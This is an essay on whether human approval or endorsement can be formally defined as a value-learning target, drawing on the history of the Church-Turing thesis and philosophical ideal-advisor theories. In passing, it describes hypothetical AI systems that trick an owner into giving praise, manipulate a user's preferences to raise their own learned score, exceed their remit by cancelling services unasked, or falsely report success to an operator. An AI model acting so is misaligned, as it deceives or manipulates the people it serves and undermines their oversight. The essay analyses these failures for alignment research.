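# Can a Formal Model Capture What People Would Endorse? Human Approval as a Target for Value Learning

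## What it means to capture human approval in a formal model

In value learning, an artificial intelligence system learns what to value from evidence about people, such as ratings, instructions, corrections or ordinary behaviour, instead of having programmers write its values in by hand. Such a system needs a learning target, and a popular candidate is human approval. On this view, the system should do what people approve of, or what they would approve of if they knew more and thought for longer. That description is informal, and a machine acting on its own needs an exact one. The Church-Turing thesis is a famous case of an exact definition replacing an informal idea. It holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by following rules. Nobody has yet established a counterpart for approval.

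The case for learning values starts from the problems with writing them down by hand. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considers the goal of ridding a patient of cancerous cells without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. He also recalls a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then have an intelligent system maximise the happiness it recognised. The easiest way to do that is to mass-produce small animatronic figures that look happy, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. Soares compares specifying values to spotting cats in a video. Hardly anyone could write out a rule for spotting cats, but a trained recogniser does it well enough, so perhaps a system could also learn to recognise good outcomes.

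A system needs more than data to learn values. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, points out that learning means adjusting in response to error, and error only exists relative to a standard. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen because it already had a fixed standard, winning. If winning itself were open to revision, the revisions would have to be judged by some further standard, which would be the real goal. Petersen takes a solution from Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*: give the system a fixed goal that it knows only by description. Bostrom's example is the goal of realising whatever values he has written down and sealed in an envelope. The system can then revise its beliefs about what is in the envelope without changing its goal.

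The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 21* illustrate the difference this makes. Suppose an owner calls some of a system's actions "friendly". A system built to seek reward would try to hear the word as often as possible, even by tricking the owner. A value learner treats the word as evidence of something else, and tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable. One commenter objected that the training data contains only the word, so the goal "make the owner say it" fits the data just as well. This objection seems right if the learner has data but no criterion. The reply was that the learner must treat the word as an effect of the thing it values, and data cannot supply that instruction.

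### A formula with an empty place

The usual way to write down a goal is as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists justify this with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem assumes that a person's preferences are coherent in three respects and meet a technical condition called continuity. Completeness requires that, of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Independence requires that her preference between A and B doesn't change when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead. If her preferences meet all these conditions, her choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary,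 as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness is therefore, as Bostrom describes the predicament, looking for a utility function that captures happiness. The value learner does not need to have found it. In the version that Petersen sets out, which Bostrom adapted from a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey, the system considers many candidate functions at once and estimates the value of a world *w* as

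Û(*w*) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(*w*) × P(ν(Uᵢ) | *w*)

Here Uᵢ(*w*) is the score candidate *i* gives to world *w*, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the "value criterion", the test a function must pass to count as the right one. P(ν(Uᵢ) | *w*) is the probability that candidate *i* passes, given that the world is *w*. The system multiplies each candidate's score by that probability and adds the results.

In an invented example, an assistant with access to Ana's email and bank account notices that she pays every month for a gym, a newspaper and two film services but hardly uses them. It assigns probabilities to three candidates for what matters to her: 0.5 to saving money, 0.3 to having access to things she might want, and 0.2 to having control over her own decisions.

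| What the assistant does | Money (0.5) | Access (0.3) | Control (0.2) | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels everything unused without asking | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Leaves everything alone | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Shows Ana a list and cancels what she picks | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7.9 |

Showing her the list has the highest expected score. If the assistant then reads an email in which Ana worries about the rent, and shifts its probabilities to 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, the expected score for cancelling without asking rises to 9.16 and the one for showing the list falls to 7.18. The scores in the table stay the same, so the change comes entirely from the assistant's revised beliefs about which column applies.

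The sum depends on the units chosen for each column. Multiplying every number in the control column by ten leaves the preferences it expresses unchanged, since the unit was arbitrary. But with the second set of probabilities, the list now scores 10.78 against 9.52, and the decision flips. Somebody has to decide how to scale each candidate's numbers relative to the others, and Soares notes that such problems strongly resemble those of combining votes.

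The words "given *w*" can cause a worse problem. Suppose the assistant could first spend some of Ana's savings on a week of messages persuading her that only money matters, and then cancel everything, including a service she does use. This option scores 9 for money, 1 for access and 0 for control, which is worse in every column than cancelling without asking. But in that world Ana really would put money first, so the probabilities become 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the estimate is 8.66. That is higher than the estimates for the other three options, which keep the original probabilities. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) proves, for a formula of the same shape, that an agent that can influence its own learning process may accept a certain loss on every candidate reward to maximise the value of the process.

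Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, attributes the problem to a difference between learning facts and learning values. An agent that learns values already has some, and these can affect what it will learn. He reports a full solution for agents that hold probabilities over utility functions, but says this class may be too restrictive. In Ana's case, the criterion has to change. If ν refers to what she would have endorsed before the assistant began influencing her, the assistant gains nothing by sending the messages.

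Much depends on ν, which the formula leaves undefined. The envelope is one way to define it. Petersen offers a more down-to-earth definition, "do what humans would find most rewarding". The reading-group notes list a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which the right values are those that a simulated person would report if given an enormous amount of computing power. ν could also be defined as "people would endorse this function", which makes P the probability that Ana would endorse a given function as the guide to what the assistant does for her. Petersen objects that the whole scheme, besides being hopeless to compute, pushes much of the problem back a step. If ν is defined by endorsement, much of the problem becomes defining "endorse".

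### Approval now, approval later, endorsement

Approval can mean a person's judgement now, their judgement after seeing the result, or their endorsement, which is approval they would still give after learning more and thinking longer. For example, an assistant tells Ana on Monday that it has cancelled four of her subscriptions, including a newspaper and a gym, saving her sixty pounds a month. She is delighted. On Thursday she needs the newspaper's archive for an evening course, finds that she has lost access, and is annoyed. After thinking about it for some months, she might decide that she never needed the archive and had been keeping the gym out of guilt, and be glad after all. Or she might decide that she does not want software making such choices for her, even when it chooses well. Only this later judgement might count as endorsement, and that depends on how well those months informed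 her.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how people's ratings changed once they learned the outcome. In the study, 200 people used a chatbot to shop for products whose features they could not see, under a stated requirement such as an 8K screen. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. One chatbot was trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome, with a language model standing in for the customers in both cases. The first chatbot averaged 3.74 immediately and 2.65 in hindsight, with a regret rate of 0.64, based on whether buyers kept or returned the item. The second averaged 3.69 and then 3.71, with a regret rate of 0.23. The two chatbots' immediate ratings were therefore nearly the same. This was an easy setting for hindsight, unlike Ana's gym membership, because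 each shopper had one clear requirement and found out within minutes whether the product met it.

An operator can also see a result without knowing everything important about it. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the money this saves on the operator, and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second course for years. Waiting does not turn that approval into endorsement, because the operator never learns that the friend was abandoned.

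Some formal work uses "endorsement" to mean approval by the actual person at a later time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) defines a condition called reflective endorsement, which requires that the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end of the period, stay below some tolerance. This matches endorsement in the stricter sense only if she has learned and thought in the meantime, and if the system did not produce the preferences that lead her to approve of it. Kanwal and Tran recognize the second worry and want separate limits on manipulation.

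The obvious practical answer is to ask Ana first. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, instructs them to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions. Asking is good practice, and it would have saved the newspaper archive if Ana had remembered the course. But her answer is another approval given now, so it is evidence about what she would endorse, and it can be wrong.

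### The two halves of the claim

A formalisation thesis is the claim that an informal notion and an exactly defined one apply to the same cases. For endorsement, the thesis is that a case satisfies the formal condition if and only if people would endorse it. This combines two claims that can fail separately: that everything people would endorse satisfies the condition, and that people would endorse everything that satisfies it.

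If the condition is too narrow, it excludes some things people would endorse, and a system that keeps to it will never choose them, however good they are. In the Dewey-Bostrom formula, if the function Ana would endorse fails the test ν, a system that has the exact test gives that function probability zero, and no later evidence about Ana can raise it. She gets the best of what remains, which could be anywhere from decent to dreadful.

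The condition could instead be too broad. Suppose a million plans satisfy it and ten of them would horrify her. If a plan were chosen at random, the chance of getting one of those ten would be one in a hundred thousand, a risk most people would accept when hiring a plumber. But a strong optimiser chooses the plan with the highest score, so she will get a horrifying plan if one of the ten scores highest.

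Bad plans are likely to be among those that score highest. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimising a function of many variables, where the objective depends on only some of them, will often set the others to extreme values. Hibbard's recogniser took no account of the size or moral worth of the things that looked happy, so the best-scoring worlds are full of tiny, worthless ones. Systems far short of superintelligence can also produce unexpected solutions. When Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit, it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. Soares calls such solutions "unforeseen maximums" and doubts that patching helps, because a system forbidden one route to a high score will take the nearest route still open. A formal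 condition could therefore agree with people's judgements on every ordinary case anyone thought to check and still fail on the cases an optimiser would find.

### Correct, learnable, and worth aiming at

Whether a definition of endorsement is correct is a separate question from whether a machine could ever apply it. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* isolates the task of defining the behaviour people want from an AI system by assuming unlimited computing power and unlimited data, even data from placing a person in arbitrary simulated environments with false memories of how they got there. With no limit on resources, a failure means the definition itself is wrong, but a definition that succeeds may still be useless in practice.

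A formal model of human approval can be correct only if there is a fact about what people would endorse, and several recent papers give reason to question whether there always is one. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) starts from the view that people seldom have ready-made preferences and form them by reflecting when a new situation demands it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), which proposes asking users for a judgement immediately and again after the consequences are visible, concludes against assuming that people have stable preferences a system could simply extract. If Ana had no view about the gym until the assistant asked, and the wording of the question helped to form it, then "what Ana would endorse" may not refer to anything until a procedure of reflection is specified. This does not refute the thesis, but it does mean that what people would endorse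 may be less definite than the formal model of it.

Research on whether a system can learn human values mostly takes for granted what it should learn. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the job into learning what each value means in a given domain and learning how a particular agent combines them. In its route-choice example, an agent that values efficiency most still prefers the less efficient road once its other values are counted. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) addresses generalisation, which means inferring people's values about new outcomes from the values a system has already observed. It argues that a system can infer some values from others because they are related as means and ends. For example, an assistant that knows Ana wants to run a marathon has a reason not to interfere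 with her going to the gym. Even a system that succeeded at either task might not have learned what people would endorse. People's approval on Monday is easy to collect but, as the shopping experiment showed, it can be a poor guide even to their approval on Thursday.

Endorsement may also be the wrong target, however well it is defined. Ana might endorse, after full reflection, a plan that drops her brother from the family film account and leaves him to pay for his own. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object more generally to using preferences as a target. They doubt that people's values satisfy completeness, since someone may prefer neither savings nor control to the other, yet not be indifferent between them. A formula that combines only utility functions cannot represent such a person. They would instead align an AI system with standards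 suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, which would presumably cover how the plan treats Ana's brother. But they also want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on those standards. People would then be approving rules instead of particular outcomes, and what they would agree to is no easier to define exactly than what they would endorse.

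## How the claim that Turing machines capture calculation was supported

Calculation had no exact definition until the 1930s. For most purposes people didn't need one, because anyone who claimed to have a method could write it down for others to try. In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that would decide, for any formula of a basic system of logic, whether that system can prove it. They called this the main problem of mathematical logic and expected a solution. Proving that no such method exists requires an exact definition of a method, because the proof has to rule out methods nobody has thought of yet. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that there is no such method, and each had to propose a definition first.

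### Effective methods and their formal replacements

Logicians call the relevant methods "effective". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions. An effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. If someone follows them without error, they produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle follow them with only pencil and paper. Following them takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets all four conditions. So does the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its parts. The account is informal because it includes no exact test for whether a step takes ingenuity.

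These conditions assume an idealised person who makes no mistakes, never tires and never runs out of paper. The truth-table test therefore counts as effective, even though it is impractical for a formula with more than a few parts. Definitions of endorsement also idealise people, but a few more months of thought might change Ana's answer about her subscriptions, whereas extra time only lets someone finish a multiplication.

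Several exact definitions of calculation appeared within a few years. Church and his student Stephen Kleene worked with lambda-definable functions, whose values come from repeated substitution. In 1934 Kurt Gödel, building on the work of Jacques Herbrand, defined the general recursive functions, whose values follow step by step from a set of equations. Turing described a machine with a tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table specifies, for each state and symbol, what the machine prints, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Emil Post imagined a worker in an endless row of boxes who can mark the box he is in, erase its mark, check whether it is marked, and step left or right.

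These definitions look very different, but they are extensionally equivalent, meaning they apply to the same cases. Church and Kleene proved that the lambda-definable functions of positive integers are exactly the recursive ones, and Turing proved that his machines compute the same functions.

Showing that this class matches what effective methods can calculate requires two claims. The first is that an effective method exists for everything a Turing machine computes. This is easy to show, because the machine's program is itself a list of exact instructions that a person could follow without ingenuity. The second and harder claim, the Church-Turing thesis, is that Turing machines can compute everything an effective method can calculate. For a formal model of endorsement, each corresponding claim needs support: that people would endorse everything the model approves, and that the model approves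 everything people would endorse. A strong optimiser tests the first of these most severely, although its counterpart was the easy one for Turing.

### Turing's analysis of a person calculating

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, concedes that every argument for his thesis must in the end appeal to intuition and is therefore "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He offers three kinds of argument: a direct appeal to intuition, a proof that two definitions are equivalent, and examples of large classes of numbers that his machines can compute.

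Turing's appeal to intuition starts by replacing the question of which numbers people can calculate with the question of what a person can possibly do while calculating one. His "computer" is a person with a pencil, since the word was still a job title at the time. She might, for example, be adding 478 and 256 in columns.

Turing begins with the paper, which he imagines ruled into squares like a child's arithmetic book. Elementary arithmetic sometimes uses the page's two dimensions, but he thinks it never has to, so he replaces the page with a tape, a single row of squares. The computer could copy her columns one after another, as 4, 2, blank, 7, 5, blank, 8, 6, blank, and put each figure of the answer in the blank next to its column.

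She has a finite stock of symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would differ too slightly for her to tell apart. Turing makes this precise in a footnote, which measures the distance between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The limit hardly restricts her, because she can always string symbols together. But she can't read a long string in one look. Turing points out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. So there is also a bound, B, on how many squares she can observe at once, and three are enough for the addition.

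Her next step depends on the symbols in front of her and on her "state of mind". Turing assumes that she needs only finitely many states of mind, again because if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that she would confuse them. Addition, for example, takes two states, "nothing to carry" and "carry one". If a task seems to need more complicated states of mind, she can write more on the tape instead.

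He then splits her work into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In each one she alters at most one symbol, in a square she is already observing, or shifts her attention to a square within a fixed distance L of one she was just observing. Her state of mind may change at the same time. Turing argues that finding a distant square by a special mark, as a reader finds a numbered theorem, also breaks down into small steps. A reader who needs Theorem 157767733443477, for example, has to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil.

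A table can now take her place. To add a column, it needs 200 entries, which cover ten possible digits above, ten below, and carry or no carry. The entry for 7 and 5 with one to carry is "write 3 and carry one". The same 200 entries, with a few more for starting and stopping, are enough to add numbers of any length. For calculation in general, Turing builds a machine that has an internal state for each of her states of mind, scans B squares at a time and moves up to L squares. An ordinary Turing machine, which scans one square and moves one square at a time, can do the same work in more steps.

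Her states of mind are the most doubtful part of this argument, since a mind might be able to do more than any machine. Turing therefore gives a version without them. Suppose that after each step she leaves and forgets what she did. She must leave herself a note with instructions for carrying out the next step and writing the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape then determine how the work continues, whatever her state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that however rich a state of mind may be, it contributes to the calculation only a choice of operation for each arrangement of symbols she might see, and a finite table can record those choices.

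Turing's argument shows that if a person who calculates has these limits, a Turing machine can calculate whatever she can. Turing's student Robin Gandy called this the outline of a proof, though logicians still dispute whether anyone can prove the thesis itself. Gandy also thought that Turing had moved too quickly from a two-dimensional page to a one-dimensional tape. Gödel, who admired the analysis, later objected to its assumption that a person has finitely many states of mind, arguing that mind "is not static, but constantly developing".

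Gödel's objection seems weak for arithmetic, because a human computer who has a new idea halfway through a sum and acts on it is no longer following the method. The objection would be much stronger against a similar analysis of endorsement. People who reflect on their values are supposed to develop, and a finite table of Ana's present responses would leave out the changes that reflection is meant to bring about.

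### Proving that two definitions are equivalent

Turing offers an equivalence proof "in case the new definition has a greater intuitive appeal". A reader who finds another definition more natural than machines can then be as confident in the machine definition as in the one she prefers. Epstein and Carnielli (1989), in *Turing and Post on Computability*, connect this remark with the appendix where Turing proves his definition equivalent to Church's. But the argument Turing labels as this type of argument is about Hilbert's logic.

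The argument concerns infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Turing counts a set of axioms as defining a sequence if the axioms are consistent and, for every *n*, Hilbert's logic can derive from them either that the *n*th figure is 1 or that it is 0. He then describes a machine that works through all the provable formulas of the logic. To find the *n*th figure, the machine writes down the two candidate formulas and compares each provable formula with them until one matches. There must eventually be a match because the axioms settle every figure, so a machine can compute any sequence that axioms define in this sense. Conversely, Turing describes the workings of his machines in the language of the logic, so that axioms define any sequence a machine prints.

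The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gap in a similar argument by Church. He supposed that a function is effectively calculable if some suitable logic can prove each of its values, and set out to show that all such functions are recursive. The argument works only if the rules of the logic are recursive too. Church required them to be effectively calculable, then interpreted this to mean recursive, which assumes the equivalence in question. He gave little support for this step, which the logician Wilfried Sieg calls the "stumbling block" in the argument. Turing avoided the gap by choosing a particular logic and specifying a machine for it.

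### Examples, and an earlier definition that failed

The examples in Turing's paper include π, *e*, every real number that is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and the real zeros of the Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe vibrating drums. For π he uses the series

π = 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)

A person who adds up these terms gets closer to π, but she also needs to know how close she is. Turing therefore requires a computable rule that gives, for any margin of error, a point in the series after which the running totals differ from one another by less than that margin. In this series the error is never larger than the next term, so 200 terms bring her within 0.01 of π. Turing proves that a machine can compute the limit whenever such a rule exists.

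Kleene later extended the survey and found that every effectively calculable function anyone had investigated was computable by a Turing machine. Every known way of making new calculable functions from old ones also had a counterpart for making new machines from old ones. This second finding is stronger evidence than a longer list of examples, because it covers functions that nobody had checked.

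A definition that included everything would pass any test of this kind, so it matters that Turing's excludes some numbers. There are more real numbers than programs, so there must be numbers that no machine computes. Turing also describes a particular well-defined sequence and proves that no machine can compute it. With all the possible machines numbered, the sequence has 1 in the *n*th place if machine *n* keeps printing figures forever and 0 if it does not.

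A definition of calculation can fit many examples and still be too narrow. In 1923 the logician Thoralf Skolem introduced what are now called the primitive recursive functions, which repeat a step a number of times fixed before the repetition begins. Addition, multiplication, powers and factorials are all primitive recursive, so someone who tested this class as a definition of calculation on ordinary arithmetic would have found no exceptions. Ackermann described an exception in 1928. It is based on a series of functions in which multiplication is repeated addition, taking powers is repeated multiplication, and each later function repeats the one before it. Every function in the series is primitive recursive. But a function that takes the level in the series as one of its inputs outgrows all of them and is not primitive recursive, although a person can calculate it by rule. A definition of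 endorsement that fits everyday choices could fail on other choices in the same way.

A general recipe can also find calculable functions that a definition leaves out. Suppose a person can list all the functions in a class by rule, as *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, and can calculate each of them. Then she can also calculate *g*(*n*) = *fₙ*(*n*) + 1, which differs from every function on the list and so is not in the class. The recipe shows that the primitive recursive functions leave out a calculable function, but it doesn't show this for Turing's definition. A list of all Turing machines includes some that run for ever without giving an answer, and no machine can reliably separate these from the rest, so the recipe does not yield a rule for calculating *g*. Turing's definition therefore passed a test designed to find exceptions, as well as fitting the examples its supporters chose.

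### What persuaded Gödel, and what worried Post

The idea that lambda-definability might cover all of calculation began with examples. As Chen recounts in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (2026), Church had almost convinced himself that not even the function taking each number to the one before it was lambda-definable. In 1932 Kleene worked out how to define it. Every function he tried after that also proved lambda-definable, and Church began to ask whether all effectively calculable functions were.

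Church told Kleene in a letter of November 1935 that Gödel had regarded his proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church had offered to prove that lambda-definability included any definition Gödel might propose that seemed even partially satisfactory. Gödel's 1934 lectures contained such a definition, that of the general recursive functions, although he was not convinced that it covered every possible kind of recursion. Church and Kleene proved it equivalent to lambda-definability. By Kleene's account, Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only when Turing's formulation appeared. Gödel later described Turing's analysis as correct "beyond any doubt". In a 1937 review of Turing's paper, Church acknowledged that Turing's formulation made the match with the ordinary notion of effectiveness immediately evident.

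If Kleene was right, Gödel had not been convinced by the examples or by an equivalence with his own definition. One logician's reaction doesn't settle how much each kind of evidence is worth, but Gödel's makes sense, because neither a list of successes nor a proof of agreement rules out some quite different way of calculating that lies outside the class. Turing's analysis gives a reason to think there is none, and anyone who doubts it can say which of his assumptions about the person with the pencil she rejects.

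Church had proposed to define effective calculability as recursiveness. In a 1936 paper that Epstein and Carnielli reprint, Post objects that presenting this identification as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". He calls it a working hypothesis, though he grants that Church and others had already taken it well beyond that stage. He plans to describe wider and wider versions of what a worker could do and to show that each reduces to the simple task of marking boxes. Success would turn the hypothesis into something like a natural law about what human beings can do in mathematics.

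Post's warning applies at least as strongly to approval. If a developer defines "what users endorse" as whatever they rate highly at the end of a conversation, the drop in shoppers' ratings that Liang and colleagues found could not count as evidence of a mistake, because the first rating would be correct by definition.

### What agreement between definitions can show

By 1952 Kleene could list several more definitions that had turned out to be equivalent, and many people now regard this agreement as very strong evidence for the thesis. It is the standard example of a convergence argument, which infers that a definition is right because independently devised definitions pick out the same cases. The logician Georg Kreisel was not persuaded and asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" A proof of equivalence shows that the definitions are either all correct or all incorrect. Elliott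 Mendelson made the same point more gently, allowing that the definitions might all define a concept related to effective calculability but not identical to it.

Agreement between definitions is stronger evidence that they are correct when people reached them independently. Suppose two people each have an even chance of defining some concept correctly. If they work independently, and two wrong definitions coincide one time in ten, the chance that both are right is 0.25 and the chance that both are wrong in the same way is 0.025. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.25/0.275, or about 0.91. Now suppose that both start from the same assumption, which has an even chance of being sound and leads them to the same definition whether or not it is sound. They are then certain to agree, so the probability that they are right stays at 0.5.

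The definitions of the 1930s fall between these extremes. Church, Kleene and Gödel discussed the problem with one another in Princeton, and Post knew Church's work. Turing reached his definition separately and learned of Church's proposal while preparing his paper for publication. His starting point, a person looking at squares on paper, also has little obviously in common with Church's, which was substitution in a symbolic calculus. Later agreements probably carry less weight than their number suggests, because after 1936 anyone whose new definition gave a different class of functions had good reason to think it mistaken and revise it.

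Definitions can also agree on the wrong class. If a programming language has only basic arithmetic and loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, its programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which Skolem defined in a very different way. This agreement shows that the class is natural and stable, but it isn't the class of everything that people can calculate by rule, because it leaves out Ackermann's function.

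Chen argues that mathematicians use such agreement, which he calls confluence, for different purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to predict how other definitions will compare. Church expected other plausible definitions to be no broader than his, and Post predicted that his system of boxes would turn out equivalent to recursiveness. Another is to save work by describing an algorithm in ordinary words and trusting that anyone who wanted to could write it out formally. This shortcut doesn't require the definitions to capture an informal notion. Noam Greenberg, for example, appeals to "some kind of Church-Turing thesis" in a theory of computations that run for infinitely many steps, about which nobody had everyday intuitions beforehand.

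Agreement can also show that a result does not depend on how the problem is written down. Chen takes an example from Udi Boker and Nachum Dershowitz. It is generally hard to tell whether a network contains a route that visits every point exactly once. But the problem becomes easy if the network's description lists its points in the order of such a route whenever one exists. Checking the list is then enough, because whoever wrote the description has already done the difficult work. The formula for estimating what Ana would endorse had a related weakness, because its result depended on an arbitrary choice of units.

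None of these uses establishes that a definition is the intended one. Chen distinguishes evidence that a formal concept is correct from evidence that it is fruitful or robust, and leaves all of these to a sequel. He does, however, describe a definition that was plainly incorrect. In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani published a definition of quantum Turing machines that placed no restriction on certain numbers governing the machine's steps. Leonard Adleman and colleagues showed that such machines could solve problems no ordinary computer can solve, because the answers could be encoded in the digits of those numbers. Bernstein and Vazirani's 1997 journal version allows only numbers that a computer can calculate efficiently. Researchers could recognise the flaw because they already had a firm idea of what a realistic machine should be unable to do. Ideas about what people would endorse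 are less firm, so a similar flaw in a definition of endorsement might be mistaken for a discovery about human values.

### A yardstick for other theses

The case for the Church-Turing thesis was strong because it had these features:

1. The informal notion was narrow. It excluded ingenuity, and idealising the person did not change the answers she was supposed to reach.
2. One half of the claim was easy to check, because a person can carry out any Turing machine's program by hand.
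3. Turing derived the definition from specific assumptions about a person doing the task, and a critic could dispute them one at a time.
4. Definitions with different starting points provably picked out the same class, and details such as the number of squares in view made no difference to it.
5. The definition covered large classes of known cases, withstood a general recipe for producing exceptions, and still excluded something.
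6. At least some of its supporters treated it as a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

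## Philosophical analysis of what a person would endorse

Turing reached his definition by asking what a person can do while calculating. Philosophers have similarly tried to define value by asking who must favour a thing for it to be good, and what condition that person must be in. Their usual answer is an improved person, who knows more and thinks more clearly than real people do. Most wanted to define "right" or "good for someone", but their accounts can be applied fairly easily to endorsement. On such an account, Ana would endorse a plan if the improved person would favour it for her. Whether this makes the concept exact depends on who the improved person is and what the improvements are.

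### Who judges, and with what improvements

The ideal observer that Roderick Firth described in 1952 has the least to do with Ana. On his account, calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to a summary hosted by EPFL, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly, has no personal stake, feels no passion, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Limiting the knowledge to non-moral facts avoids circularity, because an observer who already knew what was right would need some other standard of rightness. Such an observer might well object to dropping Ana's brother from the film account, but someone with no stake in Ana's life is a poor guide to what she would endorse.

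Later accounts imagine an improved version of Ana instead. In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. If Ana's wish to keep the gym comes from guilt, and fades once she sees this clearly, it doesn't count. Brandt took the relevant information from the science of the person's own day. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of this debate, reports Don Loeb's objection that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives.

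A fully informed Ana would also want odd things for herself. She would have no use for a newspaper archive, because she would already know everything in it. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) therefore treats the improved person as an advisor, and asks what he would want the actual person to want if he were to find himself in that person's position. The advisor has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of the actual person and his circumstances, and no faults in reasoning from ends to means. Railton's example is Lonnie, a miserable traveller who craves milk. Lonnie's advisor, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

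Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, defines a value as something that "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance with it. The "we" can refer to the speaker alone. Ana might never feel like going to the gym, but exercise would still be a value for her if she wanted to want it after fully imagining a life that included it. Michael Smith objected that a theory based on desire gives no reason to favour a desire about desires over a stronger desire.

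Smith (1989) set out a theory of rightness alongside Lewis's theory of value. In his later book *The Moral Problem*, he asks what a person would desire if she were fully rational, which includes having desires that are as coherent and unified as possible. Coherence is a demanding condition, but very different sets of desires can satisfy it. Suppose Ana prefers the gym to the newspaper, the newspaper to the films, and the films to the gym. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle, and each reversal gives a ranking with a different subscription at the top.

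Reflective equilibrium, a term associated with John Rawls, describes a process in which people compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise one or the other until they fit. Ana, for example, may hold that nobody should pay for things they don't use, then notice that she is glad to pay for home insurance she hopes never to need. She can restore the fit by dropping the principle, changing her mind about insurance, or limiting the principle to entertainment.

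### Whether idealisation has a justification

In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone who bases value on desire should idealise desires at all. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out his argument and replies to it. Putting a new battery in a watch makes sense because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and a new battery would improve nothing. Likewise, informing Ana makes sense if her desires track some independent fact about what is good. But on most of these accounts, her improved desires are what make things good. Enoch concludes that such theories face a dilemma, since actual desires plainly give the wrong results and improved desires give better ones only because the theorist has chosen improvements that produce them.

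Sobel answers that a misinformed desire is, in a sense, for the option as the person falsely imagines it rather than for the real option. He draws a comparison with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. Without knowing which flavour will win, the tester can vary their order and have the taster cleanse her palate. So the tester has good reasons for these precautions even though which flavour is best depends only on the taster's own liking.

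This answer seems to justify idealising a person's information. On Monday, Ana approved of losing a newspaper that she mistakenly thought she had no use for. But the answer doesn't justify requiring dispassion, as Firth does, or coherence, as Smith does, because neither gives her a truer picture of the newspaper. Sobel himself says that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it fails to forecast accurately what the options would be like.

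Railton has another reply, because he does not think the advisor's wishes make anything good. He thinks facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings do that, and the advisor's wishes are only a reliable sign of what is good for Lonnie. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that this works for things people want for their own sake. In Zhuang's example, David is bored in a foreign city and doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. If observers can tell what a fully informed David would want only by already knowing that music is good for David, the account is circular. If they infer it from his present tastes, his good is no longer independent of his psychology. If they infer it from tastes he would acquire by becoming informed, the real David may feel nothing for music and have no reason to go. The second possibility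 is a problem for a realist like Railton but not for a definition of endorsement, which is supposed to depend on the person's psychology. The third is more serious, because the fully informed David could have preferences that have little to do with the real David's.

### Whether one person could take in every life

Sobel's reply to Enoch assumes that the improved person can know what each option would be like. Sobel had argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could know this for all the lives a person might lead. In one of his examples, someone who has sampled many possible first kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody.

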